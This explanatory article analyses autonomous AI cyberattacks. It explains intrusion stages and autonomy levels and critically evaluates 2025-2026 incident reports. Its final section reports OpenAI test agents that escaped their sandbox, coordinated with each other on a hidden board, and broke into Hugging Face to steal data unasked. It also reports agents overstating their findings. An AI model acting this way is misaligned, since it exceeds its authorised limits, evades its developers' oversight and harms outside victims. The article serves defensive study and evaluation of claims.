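# Autonomous AI cyberattacks: threat models and defences against remote control and data theft

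## How an intrusion works and what an AI agent changes

An autonomous AI cyberattack is an intrusion into a computer network in which an AI agent, rather than a person, chooses and carries out most or all of the steps. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take a sequence of actions toward a goal. The operator is the person or group that gives an attacking agent its goal. Defenders worry most about remote control of the victim's machines and theft of its data. Human intruders have achieved both for decades, and an agent has to go through much the same stages, so this section describes human intrusions first.

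### The stages of an ordinary intrusion

Calder Freight is an invented company that arranges shipping. It has 300 employees, a public website where customers track their goods, an email system, and a database of contracts and prices. A criminal wants the contracts, either to sell them or to demand money for keeping them private.

The intruder first needs a way in, such as a flaw in the website's software, a working password, or an employee who opens the wrong attachment. Calder could see strange requests in the website's log, a login from a country where it has no staff, or the message with the attachment in its mail system. A firewall is a device or program that allows or blocks connections between Calder's network and the internet according to rules. Its protection is limited because a public website and a mail system have to accept traffic from strangers.

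Suppose a clerk in accounts opens the attachment. The intruder's code now runs on the clerk's laptop, which becomes the foothold, the first machine or account in the target that the intruder controls. This works only if the laptop allows unfamiliar programs to run, and the program gets whatever rights the clerk has. Security software could record that opening an invoice started another program, which does not normally happen.

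The intruder next has to control that program from outside, using a channel called command and control (C2) to send instructions and get results back. Since Calder's firewall blocks most incoming connections, the program on the laptop typically connects out to a machine that the intruder runs, which requires a permitted outbound route. Calder could notice a laptop in accounts contacting an address that no other machine in the company has contacted. Egress filtering, a set of rules on which traffic may leave a network, where it may go, and in what volume, could block the connection altogether.

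When a clerk shuts down a compromised laptop, the intruder loses access unless they have set up persistence. Persistence is the ability to keep or regain access after restarts, password changes or partial clean-up. It requires either permission to make lasting changes or a stolen password that still works. Anyone who looks for the lasting changes can see them, for example a new account that no manager requested.

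The contracts are not on the laptop, so the intruder must learn how the network is laid out, obtain credentials (account names, passwords or keys) that other machines accept, and find a route to those machines. Spreading from the foothold in this way is called lateral movement. It can be very hard to detect, because an intruder with a real password looks like an employee. When Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor, had such an intruder in 2011, its staff at first took the intruder for a new colleague. "We almost missed it," its director of cybersecurity told Dark Reading (*How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack*, 2013). Anomaly detection is meant for this situation. It raises an alert when activity departs from a recorded pattern of normal behaviour. At Calder it might flag the clerk's account opening the contracts database for the first time in four years.

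The remaining steps are collection, which means gathering the wanted data, and exfiltration, which means moving it to a place the intruder controls. Collection requires permission to read the data, and can show up in logs as thousands of records read in an hour. Exfiltration requires a route out of the network that can carry that much data, and can show up when a machine that usually sends a few megabytes a day sends several gigabytes.

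### The kill chain and ATT&CK

Real intrusions are less tidy than this, and defenders use two standard descriptions to organize them. The older is Lockheed Martin's "kill chain", a term taken from US military targeting doctrine. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance (choosing and studying the target), weaponization (building the harmful file), delivery, exploitation (getting the intruder's code to run), installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The intruder has to complete each phase to reach the next, so blocking any one of them stops the attempt.

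Defenders use the kill chain mainly for planning. Hutchins and colleagues plot its phases in a grid against six defensive actions (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy), where an empty cell marks a possible gap. For the exploitation phase, monitoring software on the machine can detect the attack and a patch can deny it. Their case study covers three attempts on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The third used a software flaw that the vendor did not yet know about, but it installed the same backdoor as the first two, and the defenders stopped it. They argue that intrusions are worthwhile only if the intruder reuses tools and infrastructure, and that defenders can recognise every reused part. The mechanism is clear enough, but three attempts reported by the company that stopped them are weak evidence for a general law.

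The other description is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do, kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalogue to exercises on a monitored part of MITRE's network, where one team imitated known intruders, another tried to catch them, and both needed the same vocabulary. ATT&CK separates tactics, which are the intruder's goals, from techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. The first public release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. In the release described in MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026), the part covering company networks had 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques, under 15 tactics. MITRE split one tactic in two in April 2026, so older analyses count 14.

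The tactics have no fixed order, and MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that an intrusion may not include all of them. The two schemes correspond roughly to Calder's problems as follows.

| Stage at Calder | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| First access | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access |
| Foothold | Exploitation, installation | Execution |
| Remote control | Command and control | Command and Control |
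| Persistence | Installation | Persistence |
| Lateral movement | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement |
| Collection | Actions on objectives | Collection |
| Exfiltration | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |

The kill chain puts everything that happens after an intruder gains remote control into one phase. It suits defenders who want to keep intruders out, while ATT&CK helps more once an intruder is inside. Security teams use ATT&CK to find gaps in their monitoring, rehearse attacks and compare reports of different intrusions. ATT&CK makes a poor checklist, though. Strom and colleagues call coverage of every technique unrealistic, and note that the use of a valid account would rarely justify an alert without further context. According to case studies listed among the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, a high count of covered techniques can also hide weak detection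 of the ways intruders carry them out.

### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs an agent framework, which is software that gives it tools, memory and tasks. Suppose Calder's own technicians ask an agent why the tracking website is slow. The framework passes the model the goal and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to read the server's log, and the framework reads the log and adds the contents to the model's next input. The model then outputs another request based on the log, and this repeats until the model produces an answer or the framework ends the cycle.

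Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that this cycle of planning, acting and revising separates an agent from a chatbot that gives one response per prompt. They also describe frameworks in which a coordinating agent assigns subtasks to specialised agents that share a memory. Neither design is specific to attackers.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

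People use "AI attack" for very different things. Conventional malware follows instructions its author fixed in advance, and may involve no AI at all. A worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) can cross Calder's network in minutes, but it can't spread there if it depends on a single flaw that Calder has patched.

An AI can also advise the intruder, who describes a problem to a chatbot, reads the suggestion, and decides whether to try it. The intruder still does the work inside Calder's network, at human speed.

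An AI agent can carry out the steps of an intrusion itself while a human approves them. The human may approve every action or only the important ones. In MITRE's record of a September 2025 espionage campaign, an agent did most of the work, but the human intruders reviewed a summary of the collected data and approved it before exfiltration.

Finally, an AI agent can run the whole intrusion. The operator sets the target and the goal, and the agent chooses each step, from first access to exfiltration, without further human input.

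The border between the last two is blurry, because an operator who sets limits in advance and then supervises, with the power to halt, fits neither description. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes a scale of autonomy for security work, distinguishes this operator from one who approves each action. It puts full autonomy a level higher, where people learn of actions afterwards or not at all. A single intrusion can also move between degrees of autonomy from one stage to the next.

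*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since developers can let the same model in the same setting act more or less freely. A mediocre model may be running unattended while a very capable one only gives advice.

The best available count of how intruders use AI suggests that, until recently, most used it to prepare their attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used its Claude models to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% had used them for lateral movement. Yet 80% had used Claude Code, an agent for programming, so most of those with access to an agent had not used Claude to move through a victim's network. The share of accounts that the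 researchers scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample includes only one company's customers, and only those who left enough detail to classify, so it leaves out anyone who relied on an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded and used without the developer's supervision.

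ATT&CK did not help much in telling the degrees apart. Guru and colleagues could fit all 13,873 of their observations into its categories. But the account behind the September 2025 campaign, which got their maximum risk score, had used 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used. It differed from them because an agent linked the techniques together and chose the next one, and in June 2026 ATT&CK had no entry for that. MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in October.

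### What changes

An AI agent is automated like a worm but can adapt like a human intruder. In their 2011 paper, Hutchins and colleagues could treat automated and human intruders as separate problems. Worms were fast but rigid, and anti-virus software had reduced the risk from them. The serious intruders worked by hand, with what the paper calls "hands on the keyboard" access, and could adapt only as fast as people can type and think.

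Speed is the easiest change to document. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the security company found about a dozen AI agents building and testing malware on a device inside a customer's network, and that they did in days what would have taken weeks by hand. That figure covers making tools with human review, not a live intrusion, and Sophos found that the agents' notes overstated their success. The time defenders have is also shrinking. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut the deadline for federal agencies to patch the highest-risk flaws to three days, citing AI as one reason. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies expect recent advances to favour attackers in the near term because they shorten key stages of an attack.

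An AI agent also reduces the need for skilled labour. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, lists the difficulty of assembling enough experts among the reasons why sophisticated attacks at scale have been rare. Another is the difficulty of predicting what an attack will do, and it is less clear that an agent removes that difficulty. A broad range of skills is no longer a sign that a group is well funded, since the median account in the Anthropic data used AI for 16 different techniques.

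Cheap labour in turn lets an intruder make many attempts at once. Suppose one attempt on Calder has a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 22% for a dozen attempts and 87% for a hundred. These figures depend heavily on independence, since attempts that all rely on the same flaw fail together once Calder patches it. By the same arithmetic, if each attempt has a 2% chance of setting off an alert that somebody reads, a hundred attempts are as likely to expose the intruder as to let the intruder in.

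Adaptation after failure is probably the change that most weakens older thinking about defence. When a step fails, a worm stops or repeats itself, while an agent gets the error back as input and can try something else. Blocking one step still breaks the chain, as the 2011 paper says, but starting a new chain now takes little effort. The paper's argument about reuse is also weaker, because it assumes that new tools take a lot of effort to make, and the agents Sophos found had produced nearly 80 software modules. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as an address or file fingerprint, by which others can recognise the same intrusion. It is less useful if the next intrusion uses different files.

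### What stays the same

None of this lets an agent skip a stage. Sophos says attackers still need initial access, still move laterally and still take data out through channels that defenders can observe, and its analysts found little evidence of entirely new kinds of attack. An agent on the clerk's laptop has only the clerk's rights until it finds better credentials or a flaw that gives it more. If the laptop has no route to the contracts database, repeated attempts will not create one, however fast they are, although the agent may well find a route that Calder had forgotten about. The contracts still have to leave Calder's network over a connection that Calder can log, limit or refuse.

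## How to judge whether an attack was autonomous

Suppose a security company announces that an AI agent "autonomously breached" Calder Freight. The agent may have found Calder by itself, broken in and taken the contracts, or a criminal may have bought the clerk's password, logged in and told an agent to look around. Companies use the word for events close to either extreme, but the difference matters for planning a defence. If a person has to choose each victim and approve each step, the number of people doing that work limits the number of attacks, and an intrusion pauses whenever its operator is asleep or busy. Neither limit applies if the agent can do all of this without a person.

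### Six questions to ask of a report

The first question is who chose the target. If a human typed in a company's name, that person made the decision that matters most to the company, whatever the software did afterwards. Often the choice is shared, with the operator naming a type of victim, such as every website that runs a certain program, and the agent finding the ones that fit. The judgement then depends on how much the operator left the agent to decide.

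The next step is to find out who approved each escalation, meaning any step that raises the damage or the risk of getting caught, such as using a stolen password or sending data out. Publishers often write that humans kept a "supervisory" role, but that term can mean many things. A more useful test is how far the attack would have gone if the operator had stopped responding just after giving the agent its goal. An agent that waits for permission at the first escalation would have stopped there, even if its operator normally agrees within two minutes.

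Autonomy is best judged one stage of the intrusion at a time, because a claim about a whole attack may rest on evidence for only two or three stages. For example, an agent framework can include an exfiltration component that nobody ever ran. Speed is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a worm could make thousands of requests an hour. A log is much better evidence if it shows one step failing and the next responding sensibly to the cause of the failure.

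Whether data left the network is a separate question. An intruder can read a database without copying it, or copy it to another machine inside the network and never get it out. Files on a server that the intruder controls show that data left, but not whether the agent or its operator moved them.

The next step is to look at the evidence the publisher released. Indicators of compromise let outsiders check the publisher's account. If Calder finds a published address in its own logs, it has independent evidence that the intruder exists. Recovered software, logs and statements from victims also help. An agent's own notes are suspect, because Sophos found agents overstating their success, and so are an extortionist's claims about their own abilities.

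Finally, nearly all of these reports come from companies that sell security products, AI models or both. These companies usually hold the only data on the incidents, and a frightening attack helps to sell their products. That is a good reason to compare a report's title with its body and to give extra weight to anything that embarrasses the publisher, though it is no reason to think that anyone invented the incidents.

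Targets, approvals, stages and data show how autonomous an attack was. The evidence and the publisher's interests show how firmly to believe it.

### Anthropic's two cases from 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. According to Anthropic, Claude did more than technical work, as it also helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand.

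Even so, the criminal remained in charge. Three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic wrote that humans in the earlier case had been "very much in the loop directing operations", and that the intrusions had begun with compromised VPNs, which staff use to connect remotely. If the operator had fallen asleep, the attack would probably have stopped soon. The criminal certainly took data, because the extortion depended on it. The public evidence is thin. Anthropic based its account on what it could see of the criminal's use of Claude, and the ransom note it published was a simulation created by its staff.

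This attack did substantial damage despite its low autonomy. One person directing an agent stole from at least 17 organisations, more than Anthropic could confirm for the far more autonomous campaign it reported next.

That campaign, GTG-1002, is the September 2025 espionage case from the previous section. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which built an agent framework around Claude Code and aimed it at about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

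The word "largely" matters because humans still played a part. They chose the targets, and they had to deceive Claude, which Anthropic trains to refuse such work, by posing as security professionals doing legitimate tests. Claude then studied the targets without guidance, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what it found for human review. Anthropic says humans decided whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement, and what data to take out and keep. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

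The human operator's decisions were quick. In Anthropic's example of a first break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. Without an operator available, the campaign would have stalled at the first of these reviews.

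But in these examples, the approvals came later than their names suggest. Claude had already tested the flaw against the live target when the human approved exploitation. In the database theft, it had created a lasting account for itself and downloaded the results before the human approved the final exfiltration targets. Defenders therefore can't count on an attack pausing for human approval before it does any damage.

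The best-known figure from the case, that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, is a fair guide to how much of the labour AI did but a poor guide to who was in control. Anthropic based the figure on the tempo, volume and pattern of activity but gave no unit, and the AI's share varies greatly with the unit. Suppose Claude made 2,000 requests in one campaign and humans made six decisions. The AI's share would be 99.7% if measured by actions, but close to zero if measured by decisions that could have stopped the campaign. If measured by time, it would be between 86% and 99%, using the break-in example. "Tactical" also leaves out choosing the targets and building the framework.

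Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries. The operators had to validate all of its results carefully, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That much checking is hard to fit into reviews of two to twenty minutes, so the humans either did more work than the examples show or let many errors through. I trust Anthropic's account of these errors more than most of its report, since it had little to gain from calling its own model unreliable.

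Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. The report does indeed contain no address, file fingerprint or account name that another organisation could search for. It also gives no grounds for the attribution to China. BleepingComputer, a security news site, wrote that Anthropic had not answered its requests for technical information. Anthropic says in the report that it notified the authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. That may have helped the victims, but it doesn't allow outsiders to check the report's claims.

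Anthropic can partly justify not publishing a list of the attackers' technical traces. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools, whose traces turn up in many unrelated intrusions, so the list would have identified nobody. That doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't say how it linked the group to a state, and readers have to take its word for that link. Its account of how much of the work Claude did is more credible, because it had direct evidence of what Claude did. Naming its own product as the weapon went against Anthropic's commercial interests, but it also served them by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence and urging security teams to experiment with AI.

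### Google's two cases from 2026

Google's threat analysts publish jointly with Mandiant, the company's incident response unit. Mandiant's investigators work inside victims' networks, so they can see parts of an attack that a model provider can't. The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) included one such investigation, of a mass credential theft in the second quarter of the year.

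According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then assembled an agent framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned other systems, collected credentials and dealt with errors without an operator. They compromised thousands of third-party credentials in under six hours. The scans came from the first victim's own addresses, so they looked like legitimate traffic.

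By this test, the sleeping operator's attack was partly autonomous. The break-in, the framework and the instructions all depended on a person. Once the agents were running, the theft could continue unattended, and no published account mentions a person approving anything after that point. That is significantly more autonomy than in GTG-1002, but over a much narrower range of stages.

According to CyberInsider, the agents took six hours to build and launch the theft operation, after the original break-in. The thousands of stolen credentials may also have come from far fewer organisations, since one organisation can lose hundreds. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, called the case "a mass exploitation campaign in just six hours" in a statement to The Hacker News, quoted in *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). In its more restrained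 summary of the findings, CyberInsider reports that the techniques were old and that the agents stood out for how quickly and independently they combined them.

The two outlets worded Google's September caveat differently, and the difference became important ten weeks later. SiliconANGLE reported that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. CyberInsider reported that Google had seen no end-to-end pipelines for discovering and exploiting zero-days, which are flaws the vendor does not yet know about.

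On 16 November, the next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said in its title that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Google's analysts had found an agent framework, which they named exploit_agent, on an exposed staging server (a machine where an intruder keeps tools and stolen files). According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, each time a vendor fixes a flaw in popular web software, the framework works out what the flaw was, drafts an exploit and runs it automatically.

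CyberScoop, a security news site, covered the finding the same day. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reported that Google's analysts believed AI had run the attack with no human involved at any stage. But in the passages Otto quotes, Google says only that attackers automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws, which it had not previously seen them do unattended.

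Discovery and exploitation cover first access and perhaps the foothold, but not the later stages, from lateral movement to exfiltration. The server did hold material from those later stages. Investigators found scripts for exploring internal networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are programs that give an intruder remote control of a web server. They also found data taken from victims. Neither Otto nor Riley reports whether the framework or a person ran the scripts, or who copied the data.

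Google has documented automated discovery and exploitation, and it is a plausible inference that the campaign was automated through to data theft. The stolen data and the framework were on the same machine, and once an exploit has worked, an ordinary script can copy the data without any AI. But someone who worked mostly by hand and automated only the break-ins would have left much the same files. Logs linking one automated exploit to one theft would be needed to settle the question.

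The reason for the choice of targets is just as uncertain. The victim data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which could reflect the operator's preference or which sites had been slow to install a patch. The attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code. One of these comments is an instruction on where to enter the framework's access keys, so its developers expected a person to set it up, but it could still have run on its own afterwards.

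Vendors have already fixed the flaws that exploit_agent starts from. If SiliconANGLE worded Google's September caveat correctly, exploit_agent is what Google had not seen at the time. If CyberInsider did, Google's statement still stands, because a patched flaw is not a zero-day. The existence of a patch helps defenders somewhat, since a site that installs it in time is safe from an exploit derived from it. Defenders have little time, but automatically drafted exploits do not always work. After two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, received patches on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them.

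Google also had a product to sell. On the day of the announcement, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presented the shift to autonomous attacks alongside Google AI Threat Defense, which uses the company's Gemini models to counter them. The claim of "first" depends on what one counts, since an OpenAI agent had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

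### What recurs in the reports of late 2026

Several features of the Anthropic and Google cases also appear in cases that three other security companies published between September and November 2026.

A person often makes the initial break-in before an agent takes over. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked a series of campaigns for Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks. There were more than ten between July and September, according to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*. In every one, the attackers planted a web shell through a vulnerable web application and then handed the intrusion to an agent. Speed is a poor measure of how autonomous an attack was. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity over two days, or about one every ten seconds. That is quick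 for a person, but far slower than the several operations per second that Anthropic recorded for GTG-1002, where humans approved the important steps.

Publishers also tend to open with a stronger word than the details support. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* opens with a human attacker who used AI to "breach an enterprise network autonomously" as part of a ransomware attack. According to a caption further down, the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, and specialised agents carried them out. The agents were still fast, using more than 50 ATT&CK techniques in under ten hours for work that Unit 42 thinks would take human teams about two weeks. They took administrator credentials and cloud keys, but rules protecting the company's infrastructure code stopped their attempt to plant backdoors there. Some of the evidence that the attacker used the most advanced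 models is the attacker's own statement during ransom negotiations, when the attacker had a reason to seem formidable. Unit 42 closes the article by promoting its own AI defence service.

Publishers also differ in how much autonomy they attribute to attacks that use the same tool. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers using an open-source agent framework called Cairn to "autonomously breach" their targets. Google saw an intruder use Cairn in the American aerospace sector, which Riley presents as an example of automating discrete steps in a live intrusion. The two companies may have seen quite different uses of Cairn, and a reader can only tell by checking which stages of each attack it ran.

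In a campaign reported by IT Brew, the intruder tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly through an agent and partly by hand, but Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, or about 0.7%. The true number may be higher, because investigators can't confirm a breach that left no trace in the material they have.

A more autonomous attack does not necessarily steal more data. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises what TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, found on three servers that intruders had left exposed. On one server, a platform called CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, with a workflow that ran from reconnaissance to exfiltration. It had tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. The article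 describes no theft from any of them.

The theft came from the second server, where a human was in charge and used a language model to plan the work and build tools. That intruder took land and business records, credentials and email data from a mapping server that still had its default password. On the third server, an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January had used AI only to write tools. TrendAI's researchers concluded that the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors", and that AI lets attackers try thousands at once.

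*BOSSAI*, a November report by the security and backup company Acronis, comes closest to documenting both unattended agents and confirmed theft. A lone operator in Taiwan ran 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, and told the agents not to bother their operator. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, with the loss of medical and personal data.

Much of this autonomy resulted from the operator's failure to supervise the agents. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused to attack, so the operator used weaker, locally run models with their refusals removed, and these made many mistakes. The agents produced more material than one person could handle. They also made decisions about targets that were bad from the operator's point of view. They skipped a Honduran military base, which the operator might well have wanted to attack,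 because they judged it to be out of scope.

Acronis could document these failures because it could examine the operator's whole infrastructure. Google found exploit_agent and TrendAI found its three cases on exposed servers too. According to CyberInsider, Google found another exposed server with a dashboard for sorting more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Such servers are better evidence than a model provider's summary because they can contain target lists, logs and the tools themselves. But they belong to intruders who failed to secure them. More careful operators, especially those who run open-weight models on their own machines, are probably missing from the public record, so AI-run attacks may look clumsier than they are.

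### The cases side by side

"Unclear" marks points that the accounts discussed above leave open.

| Case | Who chose the targets | Who approved escalations | Stages the AI ran | Did data leave? | Evidence published | What the publisher gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations (Anthropic, August 2025) | Human | Human, throughout | Several, under direction | Yes | Anthropic's account, simulated ransom note | Shows that it polices misuse |
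| GTG-1002 (Anthropic, November 2025) | Human | Human, at a few set points | Nearly all, between approvals | Yes | Detailed account, no indicators | Promotes AI for defence, but admits misuse of its product |
| Six-hour credential theft (Google, September 2026) | Human set it up, agents scanned | No approvals reported once running | Scanning, credential theft | Yes, credentials | Account of Mandiant's investigation | Sells security services |
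| exploit_agent (Google, November 2026) | Unclear | Nobody for exploitation, unclear afterwards | Discovery, exploitation | Yes, but unclear who took it | Description of a recovered server | Promoted a defence product the same day |
| Ransomware in ten hours (Unit 42, September 2026) | Human | Human, for consequential decisions | Most, after first access | Yes, cloud keys | Table of techniques, attacker's statements | Promotes its own service |
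| Web shell campaigns (Unit 42, November 2026) | Unclear | Human made the first entry, unclear afterwards | Reconnaissance and mapping, at least | Unclear | Command counts and timings | Sells security products |
| CyberStrikeAI (TrendAI, October 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Reconnaissance and testing, with later stages built in | No theft described | Description of an exposed server | Sells security products |
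| BOSSAI (Acronis, November 2026) | Operator, with agents skipping some | Mostly nobody | Scanning and attack, extent unclear | Yes, medical and personal data | Recovered infrastructure, indicators | Sells security products |

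## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, from foothold to data theft

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to solve on isolated machines, and nobody told them to attack another company. The attack ran from first access to data theft without OpenAI's knowledge, and nobody there connected the agents with it until a week after it ended.

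The public evidence is better than for any of the cases compared above, because it comes from both the victim's side and the attacker's. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had broken in, and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It draws on the agents' transcripts and concentrates on what the agents were trying to do and how they worked together.

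### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form, and a research model that it had trained for persistence and collaboration and never meant to release. According to Wijk and colleagues, the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack.

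Many of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. A person would probably give up after a day or two, but these agents had very large budgets and rarely gave up. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to start probing the machines around them.

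From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each supposed to work alone. Within about a day, some discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal service they all used. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

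The same internal service also gave the agents an indirect route to the internet, through a flaw then unknown to its vendor. OpenAI had closed an earlier route days before. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents had overloaded the service in early July, and that OpenAI resumed the work believing it had fixed the problem.

### From stolen passwords to a foothold

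On 9 July the agents took control of a code sandbox that another company's customer had rented from a cloud provider. The sandbox had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal network. The agents used it as a base for the rest of the campaign to run programs, store material and reach the internet more freely than they could from OpenAI's machines.

The next morning an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The agents made little progress for the rest of the day. They asked for access to private datasets, but only a few requests succeeded, and others went unanswered. Hugging Face also turned some of the agents away as bots.

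Hugging Face runs a group of machines, called workers, that open the datasets people upload and prepare them for display. Early on Saturday 11 July, one agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to return its own configuration, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. This did not give the agents control of the machine. Eleven and a half hours later, another agent used a second flaw in the same process to run a command on a worker, which gave the agents a foothold.

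| When (UTC) | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Leaving the test | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, morning | Preparation | Agents control an outside sandbox and use it as a base |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Preparation | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First access | A production worker discloses its own secrets |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Foothold | An agent runs a command on a worker |
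| 11 July, evening | Remote control | Agents send instructions to several workers and get results back |
| Night of 11 to 12 July | Lateral movement | Agents gain high-level access in several clusters |
| 12 July | Collection and exfiltration | Agents download two private benchmark files |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Exfiltration | Agents download private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | End | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |

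The message board let every agent build on one agent's success, so the attempts at Hugging Face did not succeed or fail independently, unlike those in the Calder Freight arithmetic. After another agent had reproduced the first flaw and posted its work, hundreds of agents left their current tasks to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them took part.

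No person approved any of this. The agents had a custom of announcing risky steps so that others could object, and sometimes they followed it sensibly. In one case, an agent waited about 40 seconds for objections to a high-stakes step, received none, and went ahead. By comparison, the human operators in Anthropic's GTG-1002 case spent at least two minutes on their approvals.

### From one worker to several clusters

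That evening the agents installed a small control program on the worker and then on others. By the end they had run code on 41 production workers. The agents sent instructions and received results through ordinary public web services, including Hugging Face's own site, rather than communicating with the workers directly. Anyone looking only at destinations would have seen a data-processing machine contacting familiar addresses, which is much harder to notice than the unknown address in the Calder example.

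From then on, the agents relied heavily on stolen credentials. In the five hours after the first command, they found a key to Hugging Face's code repositories and another to its corporate VPN, and confirmed that a stolen token for the company's internal messaging worked. Around midnight they used a credential from a compromised worker to enter the system that manages access to the company's clusters, which are groups of machines that software operates as a unit. This gave them a list of about 54 connected destinations. Early on 12 July they started their own program in one connected cluster, with control of the underlying machine, and then another in a second cluster. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrative and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

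The two companies' material does not fully establish how much power the agents held in the clusters. OpenAI describes the midnight access as "administrator-equivalent, read-only", an odd combination. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* highlights a single shared credential that carried full administrator rights. One possible explanation is that the agents held a credential that could change almost anything but, in that cluster, used it only to read.

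Permission limits stopped some of the agents. One that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a different worker and obtained a temporary credential for the machine that worker ran on. The credential let the agent read information about that machine, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

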